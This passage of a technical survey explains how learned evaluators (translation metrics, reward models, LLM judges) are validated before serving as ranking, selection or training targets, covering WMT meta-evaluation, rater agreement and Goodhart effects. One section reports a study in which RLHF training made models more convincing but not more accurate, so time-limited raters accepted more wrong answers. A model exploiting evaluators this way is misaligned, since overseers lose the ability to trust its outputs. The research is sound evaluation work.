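# Validating a learned evaluator before using it as an optimization target

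## Learned evaluators and the three uses made of them

A learned evaluator is a model that assigns scores or preferences to the outputs of other models. Developers use learned evaluators because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because many tasks, such as translation and medical advice, have no answer key that a program could use to check outputs. They can use the scores to compare finished systems, to pick the best of several drafts, or to train a model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Validation means finding out whether the score tracks quality well enough for its intended use, and these three uses have quite different requirements.

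*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a system translates the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!" An evaluator receives both sentences and returns a score of 25%. On the scale that human annotators use for the same task, 0% means "broken", 33% "flawed", 66% "good" and 100% "perfect". Because the English is fluent, an evaluator that had learned mainly to reward fluency would score this translation much too high.

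A chatbot's answer is harder to score, because many different answers would be acceptable. In one example from *HealthBench*, a benchmark of health conversations, a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes asks what she should know about starting insulin, as her doctor wants her to do. She fears needles and low blood sugar. A language model grades the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, usually with weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9, then divides the weight of the satisfied criteria by the total weight of all the criteria. Suppose the insulin rubric had one criterion of each kind, and the important one was to address the fear of needles. A reply that met only the other three criteria would score 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76.

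### Four ways to build an evaluator

In machine translation, an automatic quality score is called a metric. The older metrics are lexical, meaning they count overlap with a reference, a human translation of the same text. BLEU measures what share of the system's word sequences also occur in the reference, with a penalty for brevity, and chrF does something similar with sequences of characters. Neither is trained, so they are not learned evaluators, but they remain the usual baseline. Their weakness is that they give low scores to correct translations that use different words from the reference.

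Neural metrics learn from human ratings instead. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) passes the source, the translation and the reference through a pretrained multilingual encoder, which turns each text into a vector. It combines the vectors through products and differences, and a small network maps the result to a score. Training minimizes the squared difference between that score and the human rating. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) uses only the translation and the reference. Because human ratings were scarce, Sellam and colleagues first trained the model on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences, made by filling in masked words, translating out of English and back, and dropping words. They also described "quality drift", in which translation systems improve and a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish the best systems of 2019.

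The recipe has since changed mainly in scale. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter language model on ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. They added synthetic examples of failures that are rare in those data, such as missing punctuation or fluent text unrelated to the source. They needed these examples because a metric trained on human ratings learns much less about errors that raters seldom saw than about the errors that ordinary systems make.

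Quality estimation (QE) metrics score a translation without a reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes adapting COMET to QE as simply leaving the reference out of its input. A well-known example is CometKiwi, which Rei, Treviso and colleagues entered in the 2022 QE competition (*CometKiwi*, 2022). QE matters for optimization because new text usually has no human reference translation.

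A reward model is a model whose score for an output serves as the training signal in reinforcement learning. Most reward models learn from pairs: annotators compare two outputs for the same input $x$ and mark one, $y^+$, as better than the other, $y^-$. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

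A one-point lead implies a 73% chance that the annotator prefers the higher-scoring output, and a two-point lead implies an 88% chance. Training minimizes the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, which is about 0.31 when the preferred output leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) trained a translation metric this way, with a margin based on how far apart the human ratings were. They found that the scores kept growing until they added a penalty for values outside the range from −3 to 3.

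Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, use the term reward model more broadly. They include LLM judges, as well as models trained directly on preference pairs with no separate scorer, whose output probabilities imply a reward. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare outputs. The simplest prompt asks for a rating from 1 to 10. With a rubric, the judge can decide each criterion separately while a program adds up the weights, or it can read the whole rubric and return one overall rating. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the criterion-by-criterion form, adds negatively weighted criteria for faults, and gives credit to responses that avoid them. A rubric sets the criteria, but a model still decides whether a response meets them, and it can be wrong.

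Gunjal and colleagues found that training on whole-rubric ratings raised HealthBench scores by up to a relative 31% over training on plain 1-to-10 ratings. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models, so some of that gain may reflect a fit to this one judge. That explanation is less plausible for the gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with known answers.

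### Ranking, selection and training

An evaluator's score for an output is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is the output's true quality and $e$ is the evaluator's error. In each use, the key factor is how the outputs that reach the evaluator relate to $e$.

Ranking is the least demanding of the three uses. A team runs two finished systems on the same test set and compares their average scores. If the developers built the systems without using the evaluator, there is little reason to expect its errors to favour one of them, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. An evaluator can therefore be fairly poor at judging single outputs and still order systems correctly. Ranking fails when one system happens to have a style that the evaluator overrates.

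In selection, the score decides which outputs are kept. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a developer draws n outputs from a policy (the model being sampled from or trained) and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner tends to have both high quality and a large positive error, since either raises a candidate's score. Errors that would cancel out in a ranking therefore accumulate in selection. If quality and error were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, half of the winner's expected lead in score over the average candidate would be error.

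An evaluator can also be used to train a policy through reinforcement learning. The policy produces outputs, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. *Translation with Thought* (2026), for example, tests BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi as rewards for a translation model, alone and in combination. The evaluator's errors in each round affect the outputs in later rounds, so the policy can end up producing text unlike anything in the data used to validate the evaluator.

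One family of metrics can fill all three roles in a single project. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of open translation models that the Google Translate Research Team built from Gemma 3. To make training data, the team drew 128 translations of each source text from a larger model and used MetricX, as a QE metric, to choose among them. MetricX then served as one of five rewards in reinforcement learning, alongside an error-marking model, chrF, an LLM judge of naturalness and a general reward model. Finally, the team used MetricX to measure the results. The 27-billion-parameter model's average MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09 (lower is better). Its score on COMET-22, which was not among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4 (higher is better).

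Human raters mostly agreed that the 27-billion-parameter model had improved, though they found no gain in the two language pairs with German as the target, and a decline from Japanese to English because of mistranslated names. The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma scores better than the original 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both metrics, but human raters scored it worse in seven of ten language pairs, better in two and the same in one. This reversal shows why a team would want human ratings, but it does not prove that training had exploited the metrics, because the human and automatic evaluations used different test sets and largely different languages.

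The uses also interfere with each other. Ranking is an undemanding use only when nobody has optimized the systems for the evaluator, and people in competitions do optimize for it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking might favour entrants who chose their outputs by QE score or by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate with the highest average metric score when the other candidates serve as references. The official ranking would be based on human evaluation.

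### Measuring how far optimization has gone

Researchers commonly gauge optimization pressure by how far the policy has moved from where it started. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimized one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which optimization changed each output's probability, taken over outputs sampled from the optimized policy. It is zero when the policy has not changed.

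For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence from the starting policy depends only on n, if ties are negligible. Let $u$ be the fraction of the starting policy's outputs that score below a given output. For that output to win, one of the n draws must produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for the best of 4 and 3.86 nats for the best of 128.

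The factor $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds n. Best-of-128 can therefore make an output at most 128 times as likely, so an output that the evaluator overrates but that turns up once in a billion samples will almost never appear. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and over many updates that output can become the standard answer. Many training methods therefore reduce the reward by a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. But the divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, not in which direction, so two policies equally far from the start may differ greatly in how much of their higher score reflects real improvement.

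Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The law doesn't specify how quickly this happens or how much optimization it takes, and optimizing an imperfect score often does improve what people care about. It is therefore useful to ask how far a particular evaluator's score can be optimized before it diverges from quality.

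### One kind of object, two research fields

Translation researchers had been training models on metrics for years before reward models became standard in chatbots. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that metrics and reward models are essentially the same kind of object, since both score generated text and are meant to match human judgment. Gehrmann also argues that the two communities studying them have little contact. The techniques used to build metrics and reward models overlap: a 2020 version of COMET was trained on pairs of better and worse translations, and ReMedy is a translation metric explicitly built as a reward model.

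To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and searched for keywords in the titles and abstracts of the works they cited. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other. Nearly 40% of the citations in reward model papers stayed within the field, compared with 15–20% for metrics papers. Gehrmann advises caution about the exact figures because the keywords miss relevant papers. For metrics papers, the contrast between citations within and across fields is also less stark than the headline result suggests, since most of their citations go to neither field.

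He adds two small experiments. In the first, he ran CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter metric from 2022, on the hard translation portion of M-RewardBench, where an evaluator must pick the one of two similarly rated translations that human raters scored higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
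|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

CometKiwi's 86 against GPT-4o's 80 from English to Chinese is the result that supports his case, and it is striking for so small a model. But Gureja and colleagues used only 100 pairs per direction, so each of those two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 to 4 points, and Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B both reached 85 in their results. CometKiwi's 18-point deficit from Chinese to English is better supported statistically than this lead. The experiment is a good reason to include metrics as baselines on reward model benchmarks, but only weak evidence that metrics are generally better.

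In the second experiment, LLM judges assessed whether a summary was attributable to its source article, using 7,793 examples from SEAHORSE, a collection of human judgments of summaries. A dedicated metric correlated with the human labels at 0.59 and the best LLM judge at 0.50. The dedicated metric had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same collection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of cases, while human raters agreed on 73%, a side result that may matter more for validation. Gehrmann infers that the two models rely on similar features of the text, in which case their agreement is poor evidence that either is right.

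Still, he does not want the fields to merge. Metrics usually measure a narrow quality under a standard definition, so a score means the same thing in different organizations. Reward models must cover many tasks and encode their developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse, which makes them hard to compare on a public benchmark. He fears a monoculture in which everyone optimizes for the same few benchmarks. He also cites Goodhart's law, since an evaluator can match human preferences well on common inputs and diverge from them on rare ones, and concludes that the fields should share methods without replacing metrics with reward models or the reverse. This last reason seems the strongest, because once a policy has been trained on a score, a high value of that score is no longer independent evidence about the policy.

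### The WMT shared tasks

Much of the evidence on translation metrics comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions called shared tasks. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) reports that WMT has included a task for validating metrics since 2008. Teams first enter translation systems in a general contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. Human annotators rate a sample of the outputs, metric developers score the same outputs, and the organizers calculate how well each metric agrees with the humans. In 2024, average agreement was 0.721 for MetricX, 0.688 for COMET-22, 0.640 for CometKiwi and 0.589 for BLEU.

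The 2025 edition merged the separate competitions for metrics and QE and compared 48 evaluators across 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per pair. LLM-based evaluators led in ranking whole systems. Three older reference-based baselines, including chrF, took the top places on single segments, which Lavie and colleagues call surprising and could not fully explain. For 2026, WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs and a new task, detecting translations that contain no errors and could be released without human review.

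The yearly repetition is valuable because each round evaluates metrics on newer systems than those in their training data, which is a direct test of quality drift. Outside teams also contribute challenge sets, test items built to expose particular weaknesses. But the core procedure checks whether a metric agrees with people about outputs that mostly were not produced to score well on that metric. That evidence is closely relevant to ranking and partly relevant to selection. For training, the evidence has to come from experiments in which someone optimizes translations for a metric and then has people read the results.

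## The human judgments an evaluator is checked against

Human raters can also be wrong, and the kind of error matters. If they err independently, for example through haste, a good evaluator looks worse than it is, and averaging more ratings removes much of the problem. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the raters share. An evaluator trained on their ratings will probably learn that error, and its agreement with them will then look like success. Validation therefore can't be more reliable than the human standard it uses, and translation researchers have changed that standard several times.

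### Three ways to rate a translation

In direct assessment, which WMT adopted as its official method in 2017, a rater gives each translation a single score from 0 to 100. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 procedure. For translations out of English, researchers and translators compared the output with the source. For translations into English, crowd workers compared it with a human reference, so they did not need to know the source language. Because some raters are stricter than others, the organizers standardized each rater's scores. Standardizing can decide the ranking when systems are close. From Chinese to English, the average raw scores of eight machine systems fell within 1.5 points, and DeepMind's system ranked first on raw scores but sixth on standardized ones.

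Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) replaces the single number with a list of errors. Professional translators read the whole document, highlight each error, and give it a category and a severity. In the version that Freitag and colleagues used, a minor error adds 1 point and a major one adds 5. A minor punctuation error adds only 0.1, and a passage too garbled to analyze scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

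An annotator scoring "I don't speak Spanish!" as a translation of "Non parliamo italiano" might mark "Spanish" and "I" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error, for a total of 10.1. Another might mark "I" as a minor error, for a total of 6.1. MQM shows the reasons for a score, but the score still depends on the annotator's judgment of severity. The weights are also partly a matter of convenience. Freitag's team tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings against the ability to tell systems apart. They did not measure how much worse a major error is for a reader.

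Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines the two approaches. Annotators highlight errors and mark each one as major or minor, but don't categorize them. They then choose an overall score from 0 to 100 themselves. In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 of its 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

### How expert raters changed the rankings

To find out how much the rating method matters, Freitag and colleagues had people re-rate ten sets of translations, some human and some machine, for each of two language pairs from WMT 2020. Six professional translators per language pair marked errors using MQM, with three of them rating each segment. A separate group of professionals and a group of crowd workers gave simple ratings from 0 to 6. This design helps separate the effect of expertise from the effect of marking errors.

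The table shows where the human translations ranked, with 1 as the best.

| Human translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English to German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English to German, P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese to English, A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese to English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

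Two human translations came last in the original ratings, but professionals placed every human translation above every machine system, whether they marked errors or just picked a number. Expertise therefore seems to matter more here than the MQM procedure, although some of the difference may be noise because the professionals supplied three ratings per segment and the crowd workers only one. Researchers and translators could be unreliable too, since they were the original English–German raters who put translation P last.

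These results also change which metrics look good. WMT's comparison with the original ratings would have penalized a metric for correctly preferring the human translations. Freitag and colleagues found that most metrics agreed with the MQM ranking better than the original human scores did. This comparison uses MQM as the ground truth, which is reasonable but open to dispute.

Human reference translations can also be faulty. In 2025, WMT's annotators rated the professional references alongside the machine translations, and the English-to-Chinese reference ranked only 11th to 13th of 19. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs with strong and weak references and found that the correlations between five simple reference-based metrics and human rankings of systems were 0.14 to 0.16 lower where the references were weak.

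### How far raters agree

Experts also disagree with one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that pairwise agreement between the MQM annotators of the 2021 study was about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English. Both figures are higher than those for simpler rating scales.

Disagreement limits how well any evaluator can appear to do. Suppose each rating is true quality plus independent noise, and two raters' scores correlate at $\rho$. An evaluator that measured true quality perfectly would correlate with the average of $k$ raters at

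$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.4, an evaluator's correlation can be at most 0.63 with one rater and 0.82 with the average of three. A metric with a correlation of 0.6 could therefore be close to perfect or quite mediocre, depending on how many people rated each translation. By the same formula, an evaluator can agree with a rater better than a second rater does (0.63 compared with 0.4) simply because its scores contain less noise.

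WMT measured the reliability of its raters in two ways in 2025. All annotators rated a fixed set of control translations, which reveals anyone whose ratings are unusual. For the ESA language pairs, a second annotator also rated every translation. Lavie and colleagues treated these second ratings as a metric's output and compared them with the first annotator's. They call this a human "oracle" because it indicates what a good evaluator might achieve.

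Comparing a second human annotator with the automatic entries is most revealing for the task of marking errors. The task is scored by F1, which combines the share of marked characters that are correct with the share of true error characters found, with half credit for the wrong severity. Lavie and colleagues report averages of 47.5% for the second annotator and 13.5% for the best automatic entry. Their results by language pair give a somewhat smaller gap, about 40% to 13% over the 14 pairs with two annotators.

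Scores for individual language pairs vary widely around either average. The second annotator scored 93% from English to Maasai, where annotators often marked the whole translation as an error, but only 12% from English to Chinese and to Japanese, where the best automatic entries scored 9% and 10%. F1 is harsh when there are few errors to find, but the pattern is still a concern because people agree much less about good translations than about terrible ones, and a model optimized for quality should produce mostly good ones.

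The second test was to identify the translations that the first annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. From English to Egyptian Arabic, where many systems had answered in Modern Standard Arabic, the second annotator reached an F1 of 98%. The best automatic evaluators reached 84%, not far above the 76% scored by a baseline that never sees the translation. From English to Icelandic, however, GPT-4.1 did better than the second annotator, with 54% against 46%.

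### Preference labels and differences in values

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between two answers, and people disagree about those too. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If each labeler independently picks the better answer with the same probability $p$, two labelers agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Agreement of 73% implies $p$ is about 0.84. Under that assumption, a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of individual labels, so a reported accuracy of 80% would be close to the limit.

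One answer is not always better than the other. For the woman who is afraid of starting insulin, some raters might prefer a short, reassuring reply and others a full account of the risks, and neither group is necessarily wrong. If 60% of raters always choose the reassuring reply and 40% always choose the full account, the Bradley–Terry model scores the reassuring reply higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4 points. It gives the same lead if every rater finds the choice difficult and picks the reassuring reply 60% of the time. A policy that maximizes this reward will always produce the reassuring reply, so in the first case 40% of people will always get the reply they like less.

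More labels would make the 60% more precise but would not settle whose preference the model should follow. The developer has to decide that, and can write the decision into the raters' instructions. Keeping individual labels, not just the majority choice, at least leaves the disagreement visible. MQM partly addresses the problem with a "neutral" severity for purely subjective opinions, which deducts no points. This often works for translations, where taste can be separated from error, but it is much harder for advice on a contested question, where raters may be expressing nothing but a preference.

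### When a judge can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 to decide whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. At least three people label the same sample. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the judge agrees better with the remaining people. A statistical test then determines whether the judge does at least as well as that person, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the judge is accepted if it passes the statistical test for at least half of them.

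Comparing the judge with another human rater is a better standard than a fixed accuracy threshold because it accounts for how hard the task is for people. On the summaries Gehrmann tested, human raters agreed with each other on 73% of cases, and the best LLM judge matched the human labels on 73.9%, so the judge was about as good as another rater. That is a fairly modest achievement, since a perfect judge could reach 84% under the simple model above. This comparison is rough, and a real test would also need each person's labels on the same items.

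Passing the alternative annotator test supports replacing human annotators with the judge on outputs like those in the sample. It can't show that the judge will remain as good as a person after a policy has trained against it, because the outputs will have changed. The test also measures agreement with other people, so a judge that makes all the same mistakes as they do can still pass.

### Faults that raters cannot see

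Validation is hardest when a wrong answer looks right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which takes its reward from human preferences. Participants had a few minutes to judge whether each model output correctly answered a question about a long passage (from the QuALITY dataset) or solved a programming problem (from APPS). The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could measure the participants' accuracy on outputs from before and after RLHF.

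The study took 150 hours of human work. After RLHF, the rate at which participants accepted wrong outputs as correct rose by 24% on QuALITY and 18% on APPS. The models had become more convincing but not more accurate. The study used widely accepted rewards, whereas earlier experiments had used rewards built to be exploitable. The same result can occur without a model that intends to deceive anyone, because if raters accept some wrong answers, training on their approval makes answers of that kind more common.

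The models date from 2024, and the time limits probably made the raters easier to mislead. A programmer who could run a full set of tests would catch many of the faulty programs. But people who label data in bulk also work under time limits, and judging the models' output gets harder as models attempt problems that raters could not solve themselves.

Most of the checks described so far would miss this failure. The same answer may well mislead a second annotator, and control items show only whether a rater disagrees with the others. An evaluator that reproduced these raters' judgments exactly would get a perfect agreement score and would reward the misleading answers. An answer key that did not depend on the raters' opinions exposed the problem. Developers can build something similar by including items with provable faults, preferably from a model that has already been optimized, since such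 models produce the convincing errors. Where no such key exists, raters with more expertise are the next best option. Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowd workers tolerated subtle translation errors more than professionals did.

### Making scarce ratings go further

Expert ratings are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer of them. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) used no new human ratings. They prompted a language model to alter reference texts at six levels, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and tested whether metrics gave lower scores to the more damaged versions. They then compared the resulting ranking of metrics with the ranking based on human judgments.

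The two rankings matched well for questions in Czech, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96 depending on the model and prompt. For English–Czech translation, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.49. Czech–Ukrainian translation looked much better, but partly because one family of metrics discards Cyrillic letters and is therefore easy to identify as bad. Eigler and colleagues suggest that English–Czech is difficult because the systems are all strong. Synthetic damage seems useful for rejecting poor metrics in a language with no ratings. It is weak evidence about an optimization target, because it tests only for the kinds of error that someone thought to ask for. The language model that writes the damaged texts may also share the evaluator's blind spots.

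Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, keep the human ratings but combine them with automatic scores. In their method, prediction-powered evaluation, people rate two systems' outputs on a small sample of inputs, and a metric scores those outputs and many more. Let $\bar d_L$ be the average human score difference between the systems on the rated inputs. Let $\bar f_L$ and $\bar f_U$ be the average metric differences on the rated and unrated inputs. The estimate of the true human difference is

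$$\hat\delta = \bar d_L + \lambda(\bar f_U - \bar f_L)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much weight the metric gets. Suppose people prefer the first system by 2 points on the rated inputs. The metric prefers it by 3 points on those inputs but by only 2.5 on the rest, which suggests that the rated sample happened to favour it. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the estimate falls to 1.75.

Even a badly biased metric does not bias the result if both sets of inputs are random samples from the same source, because $\bar f_U$ and $\bar f_L$ then have the same expected value and the correction is zero on average. The metric reduces random variation, so fewer human ratings are needed for the same precision. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and many more unrated inputs than rated ones, the share of human annotation saved is approximately $r^2$, the squared correlation between the human and metric score differences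 on individual inputs. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9%, so 910 rated inputs give the same precision as 1,000 would without the metric. A correlation of 0.6 saves 36%, so 640 are enough. With only four times as many unrated inputs as rated ones, the savings fall to about 7% and 29%.

Trusting the metric alone is much riskier. When Gao and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals from the scores of GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the intervals contained the true human difference only about 30% of the time. The combined method stayed close to 95%, but it needs care with very small samples. In simulations with 20 rated inputs, the standard version of its significance test gave false alarms up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%, though a permutation test avoided this.

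This method doesn't require the metric to stay accurate after a model has been optimized. A team can draw a fresh sample of the new model's outputs, have people rate it, and correct the metric's average score. If optimization has weakened the metric, the team saves less annotation but still gets an unbiased comparison. The correction applies only to averages, so it does not fix the individual scores that reinforcement learning uses. It also treats the human ratings as correct, so any error the raters share remains in the estimate.

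The savings have been modest so far. In five WMT datasets from 2022 and 2023, the best metric for each would save 9% to 19% of the annotation, and BLEU would save less than 2%. One version of MetricX would save only about 14% on English–German in 2022, even though its average scores for the systems had a 0.97 correlation with human ratings. That correlation is high because each system's score is averaged over many translations. The metric is much less reliable at judging which of two translations of the same sentence is better.

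## Agreement with humans across systems and on single outputs

MetricX's 14% saving implies a correlation with human ratings of only about 0.4 on single inputs, compared with 0.97 for whole systems. Averaging can produce a difference this large. Suppose every translation from system A is 3 points better than system B's translation of the same sentence, and the evaluator's score for each translation has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The evaluator will pick the better of two translations only 56% of the time, but if it averages its scores over 400 sentences, it will rank the two systems correctly 99.8% of the time.

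Researchers measure agreement separately at the system level, which compares average scores, and at the segment level, which compares single outputs. They have revised the measures at both levels as they found faults.

### Ranking whole systems

For years, the usual system-level measure was the Pearson correlation. If people give system $k$ an average score of $h_k$ and the metric gives it $m_k$, the correlation is

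$$r = \frac{\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)(m_k-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (h_k-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (m_k-\bar m)^2}}$$

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few unusually bad systems can dominate this correlation. Suppose people give four good systems scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83, and a metric gives them 73, 72, 71 and 70. The metric ranks them in reverse order, and the correlation is −1. If we add a broken system that people score at 40 and the metric scores at 30, the correlation rises to 0.99, although the metric still ranks every pair of good systems in the wrong order.

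Pairwise accuracy, which a team led by Tom Kocmi proposed in 2021, avoids this. It is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. In the example, the metric gets the four pairs with the broken system right and the other six wrong, so its accuracy is 40%. Developers often have to decide whether a new system is better than the old one, and pairwise accuracy tests the metric on that kind of decision. WMT used the measure from 2021 to 2023.

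The weakness of pairwise accuracy is that it counts the metric's ordering of each pair of systems as either right or wrong. When two systems are almost equally good, the human order is nearly random, but a metric loses as much for getting that order wrong as for ranking a terrible system above an excellent one. A metric also gets full credit for the right order even when its own scores for the two systems barely differ.

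Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares degrees of certainty. For each pair of systems, a program randomly swaps the two systems' scores on individual segments, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the first system leads by at least as much as it really did. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 favours the second, and 0.5 favours neither. With $K$ systems, a human p-value of $p^H_{kk'}$ and a metric p-value of $p^m_{kk'}$,

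$$\mathrm{SPA}(m) = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{k<k'}\left|p^H_{kk'}-p^m_{kk'}\right|$$

Suppose the human p-value for a pair is 0.02 and the metric's is 0.40. Both favour the first system, so plain pairwise accuracy is 1. SPA is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, because the human scores are much stronger evidence of a difference than the metric's scores. For another pair, with a human p-value of 0.45 and a metric p-value of 0.55, plain accuracy is 0 and SPA is 0.90.

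When human ratings are noisy, SPA can penalize a metric for being more certain than the annotators, even if the metric is right. If the human p-value is 0.30 only because there were few ratings, a metric that correctly detects the difference with a p-value of 0.01 loses 0.29.

SPA and pairwise accuracy give similar results. Lavie and colleagues calculated both for WMT25, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 on each. SPA's main advantage was that it separated the evaluators into 20 groups with significantly different scores, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.

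### How the choice of systems and documents changes the result

A system-level score also depends on which systems are in the comparison. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, studied this with two kinds of MQM error: adequacy errors, which change the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. The human ranking depends mostly on whichever kind varies more between the systems. They measure the balance as

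$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency penalties. When $\beta$ is near 1, the ranking is mainly about meaning.

Adding one system can greatly change the balance between adequacy and fluency. Suppose three strong systems have adequacy penalties of 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0 and fluency penalties of 1, 2 and 3, so that $\beta$ is 0.04. A metric that measures only fluency orders all three pairs correctly, and one that measures only adequacy orders them all incorrectly. Now add a weak system with penalties of 6 for adequacy and 2 for fluency, which raises $\beta$ to 0.90. The adequacy metric orders all three new pairs correctly, so its accuracy rises from 0 to 50%. The fluency metric's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, if a tie counts as half.

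Shayegh and Kazemi point out that WMT's systems are a small, filtered sample, and that the balance differs considerably between years and language pairs. Recent MQM datasets have tended to favour metrics that are sensitive to adequacy. Nobody knows the true distribution of translation systems, so Shayegh and Kazemi let the user choose a value of $\beta$ rather than trying to remove the bias. They then weight the existing systems to produce that value, keeping the weights as close to equal as possible. SPA then weights each pair of systems by the product of their two weights.

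To test the method, they added known signals to real metrics' scores, so they knew which version of a metric depended more on adequacy. Reweighting shifted the results in the intended direction and preserved agreement with the overall MQM scores better than an earlier method based on synthetic systems. For a team choosing a reward, the right balance presumably matches the mix of errors its own policy makes. A strong policy may make few mistakes of meaning and vary mainly in style, in which case a ranking of metrics based on weaker systems would favour the wrong metrics.

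The way scores are averaged also affects rankings, even with human ratings. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, built reference translations automatically for WMT26, and annotators rated these alongside the competing systems. Their references scored 75.8 and ranked 13th of 44 when ratings were averaged over segments, but scored 67.4 and ranked 20th when ratings were averaged within each document first. Human post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine translation, rose from eighth to second with the same change.

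Documents with video or screenshots explain much of the drop. The automatic references scored about 65 on these documents and over 82 on text-only ones. The averages imply that such documents made up about 86% of all documents but only 45% of segments. Averaging by segment suits users who care about the total volume of text, while those who care about the typical document are better served by averaging by document. The choice can move a system by seven places in the ranking, so a validation result is hard to interpret without knowing which average was used.

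### Choosing between outputs for the same input

Segment-level measures have had a different problem, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose people score two translations of an easy sentence 90 and 95, and two translations of a hard sentence 40 and 45. An evaluator gives both translations of the easy sentence 92 and both of the hard one 42. Of the six possible pairs among the four translations, it orders four correctly, for an accuracy of 67%. But it has learned only which sentence is harder, and it can't choose between two translations of the same sentence.

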